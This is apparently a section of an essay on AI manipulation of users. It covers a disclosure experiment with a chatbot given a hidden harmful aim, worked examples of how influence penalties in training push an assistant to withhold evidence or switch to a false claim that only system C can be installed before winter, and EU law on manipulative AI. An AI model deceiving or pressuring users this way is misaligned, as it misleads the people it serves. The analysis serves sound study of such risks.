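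In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure during the conversation. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged manipulative replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

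Participants rated how true a related statement was from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. Participants in the group with disclosures also trusted the chatbot's good intentions less, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0. Participants' confidence in their own ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups.

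The 12-point difference is good evidence that the disclosures worked, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. The 78% figure is less certain. Participants chose from topics on which they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. If this tendency accounted for 3 points of the rise in each group, the disclosures removed about 98% of the chatbot's effect.

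It isn't clear how much of the reduction came from understanding the tactics, because the interface also warned people about the chatbot and revealed its aim, and the experiment didn't test these parts separately. The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot. A warning that makes people distrust everything would reduce the influence of good advice too, and a baseline measured with such a warning would make honest advice look manipulative.

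The disclosures were also based on unusually good information, because the chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply and the interface had access to the plan. An outside evaluator would usually have only the text. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

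Some influence persists after disclosure. Klenk's marketing expert understood the baby adverts and still came to doubt her decision not to have children. In the prosecutor example, the judge would learn nothing from an explanation of the investigation. The disclosure baseline would show no excess influence in either case.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could set the standard themselves. A social media site could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This respects people's own aims, but the later answers may be unreliable, because successful manipulation may also change what people approve of.

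### Penalising influence in training

A developer could also use a baseline in training by subtracting a penalty for influence from the model's reward. If the penalty is the KL divergence of the user's posterior from her prior, it trains the model to withhold information, even when the rest of the reward is for informing people.

Suppose the homeowner's credence in C is 0.20 and the evidence supports 0.60. The main reward is the signed score from the comparison with the evidence, which is highest if she ends at exactly 0.60. With q for her old credences, p for her new ones, r for the warranted ones and w for the weight of the penalty,

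reward = KL(r‖q) − KL(r‖p) − w × KL(p‖q).

The table shows the final credence in C that earns the most reward on the question "C or not?".

| Weight of the penalty | Best final credence in C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.32 |

Any positive weight on the penalty has this effect. When her belief is at 0.60, moving it slightly back towards 0.20 barely reduces accuracy but immediately lowers the penalty. The assistant can keep her at 0.45 by leaving out a favourable test result or by hedging more than the evidence justifies.

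The penalty is largest when the user is most mistaken. Raising her credence that she has a gas leak from 0.01 to 0.60 incurs a penalty of 2.09 nats, more than five times the 0.38 nats for raising her credence in C from 0.20 to 0.60. Training with this penalty would therefore discourage a model most strongly from telling her something when she most needed to know it. Using her natural change as the baseline doesn't solve the problem, because she might never have discovered the leak without the assistant.

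### Influence on unmeasured questions

Penalizing a model's influence on one question can also push it to influence answers to other questions. Suppose a heating company rewards its assistant for sales of system C and subtracts half the KL divergence on "Which system is cheapest?". The assistant can argue that C is cheapest, falsely claim that only C can be installed before winter, or make no recommendation. If the homeowner believes the false claim, her credence that only C can be installed in time rises from 0.20 to 0.80.

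| Reply | Chance of a sale | KL on cost | KL on installation | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is cheapest | 0.50 | 0.395 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Only C can arrive before winter | 0.45 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| No recommendation | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Adding the penalty changes the best reply from the argument about cost to the false claim about installation. The measured influence falls to zero, but the false claim changes the homeowner's beliefs more than the argument did.

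The method of Farquhar and colleagues has the same gap if the company marks only beliefs about cost as delicate. The argument about cost then earns no more than making no recommendation, but the claim about installation still earns 0.45. Also marking beliefs about installation as delicate closes the gap, but all three replies then earn the same reward, so the company needs some other reward for useful answers.

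The heating figures are invented, but the recommender simulation shows that protection covers only what the developer lists. Farquhar and colleagues marked users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, and loyalty changed as quickly as before. They left loyalty out deliberately because they consider it fair for a service to earn it with good recommendations. Since loyalty changed no faster, the result does not show influence shifting from preferences to loyalty.

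Developers can reduce the problem by using some questions only for testing, since a model can't learn to avoid questions that never affect its reward. They can also reward the assistant's conduct directly, for example by having an engineer who doesn't know the sales figures grade its answers for accuracy and completeness. Unlike a penalty on belief change, this rewards the assistant for explaining heating costs fully.

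### EU law on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act doesn't limit how far an AI system may change someone's beliefs. Article 5(1)(a) bans a system only if it meets three conditions:

- **Technique.** It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Distorted behaviour.** The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
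- **Significant harm.** This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

*EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a guide to these rules, says that calling this a ban on "manipulative AI" makes it sound much broader than it is. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where this distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

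These bans remain in force after the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment postponed obligations for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force. It also raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten, adding bans concerning AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent and child sexual abuse material.

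The fabricating assistant clearly uses a deceptive technique, and so does the pressing assistant when it invents a deadline. If the homeowner buys C because of these techniques, they have probably distorted her behaviour. But if C costs her a few hundred pounds more over ten years, a court might not consider that significant harm, and if C is the cheapest, she may suffer no financial harm. Article 5 might therefore not prohibit either assistant, although EU consumer law has separate rules against misleading sales practices. The complete assistant is outside the ban however much it influences her, because it uses no prohibited technique.

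The condition about decisions that people "would not otherwise have taken" needs its own baseline. Suppose the homeowner would have bought A without an assistant but C after an honest comparison, and the fabricating assistant sells her C. The assistant changed her decision compared with having no assistant, but not compared with having an honest one. A randomised trial could estimate either effect across many customers, but the court would have to decide which comparison matters.

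The code of practice for general-purpose AI covers beliefs as well as behaviour. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reports that it had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) applies to the most advanced models and requires signatories to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

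The chapter defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", either among large numbers of people or among a few who make important decisions. This can happen through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and the definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. The chapter separately defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could include a measure of belief change in its assessment. But to show that a model distorts beliefs, the company would also need evidence about the model's methods or about whether the resulting beliefs are true.

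The code fits political influence better than Article 5 does. In the eight-week study of hidden persuasion, the chatbot barely moved the average user, and it would be hard to show that any one user made a harmful decision because of it. A company running the same campaign on millions of voters would be much closer to the risk the code describes. To assess that risk, an evaluator would have to consider how many people the chatbot reached as well as how far it moved each of them.
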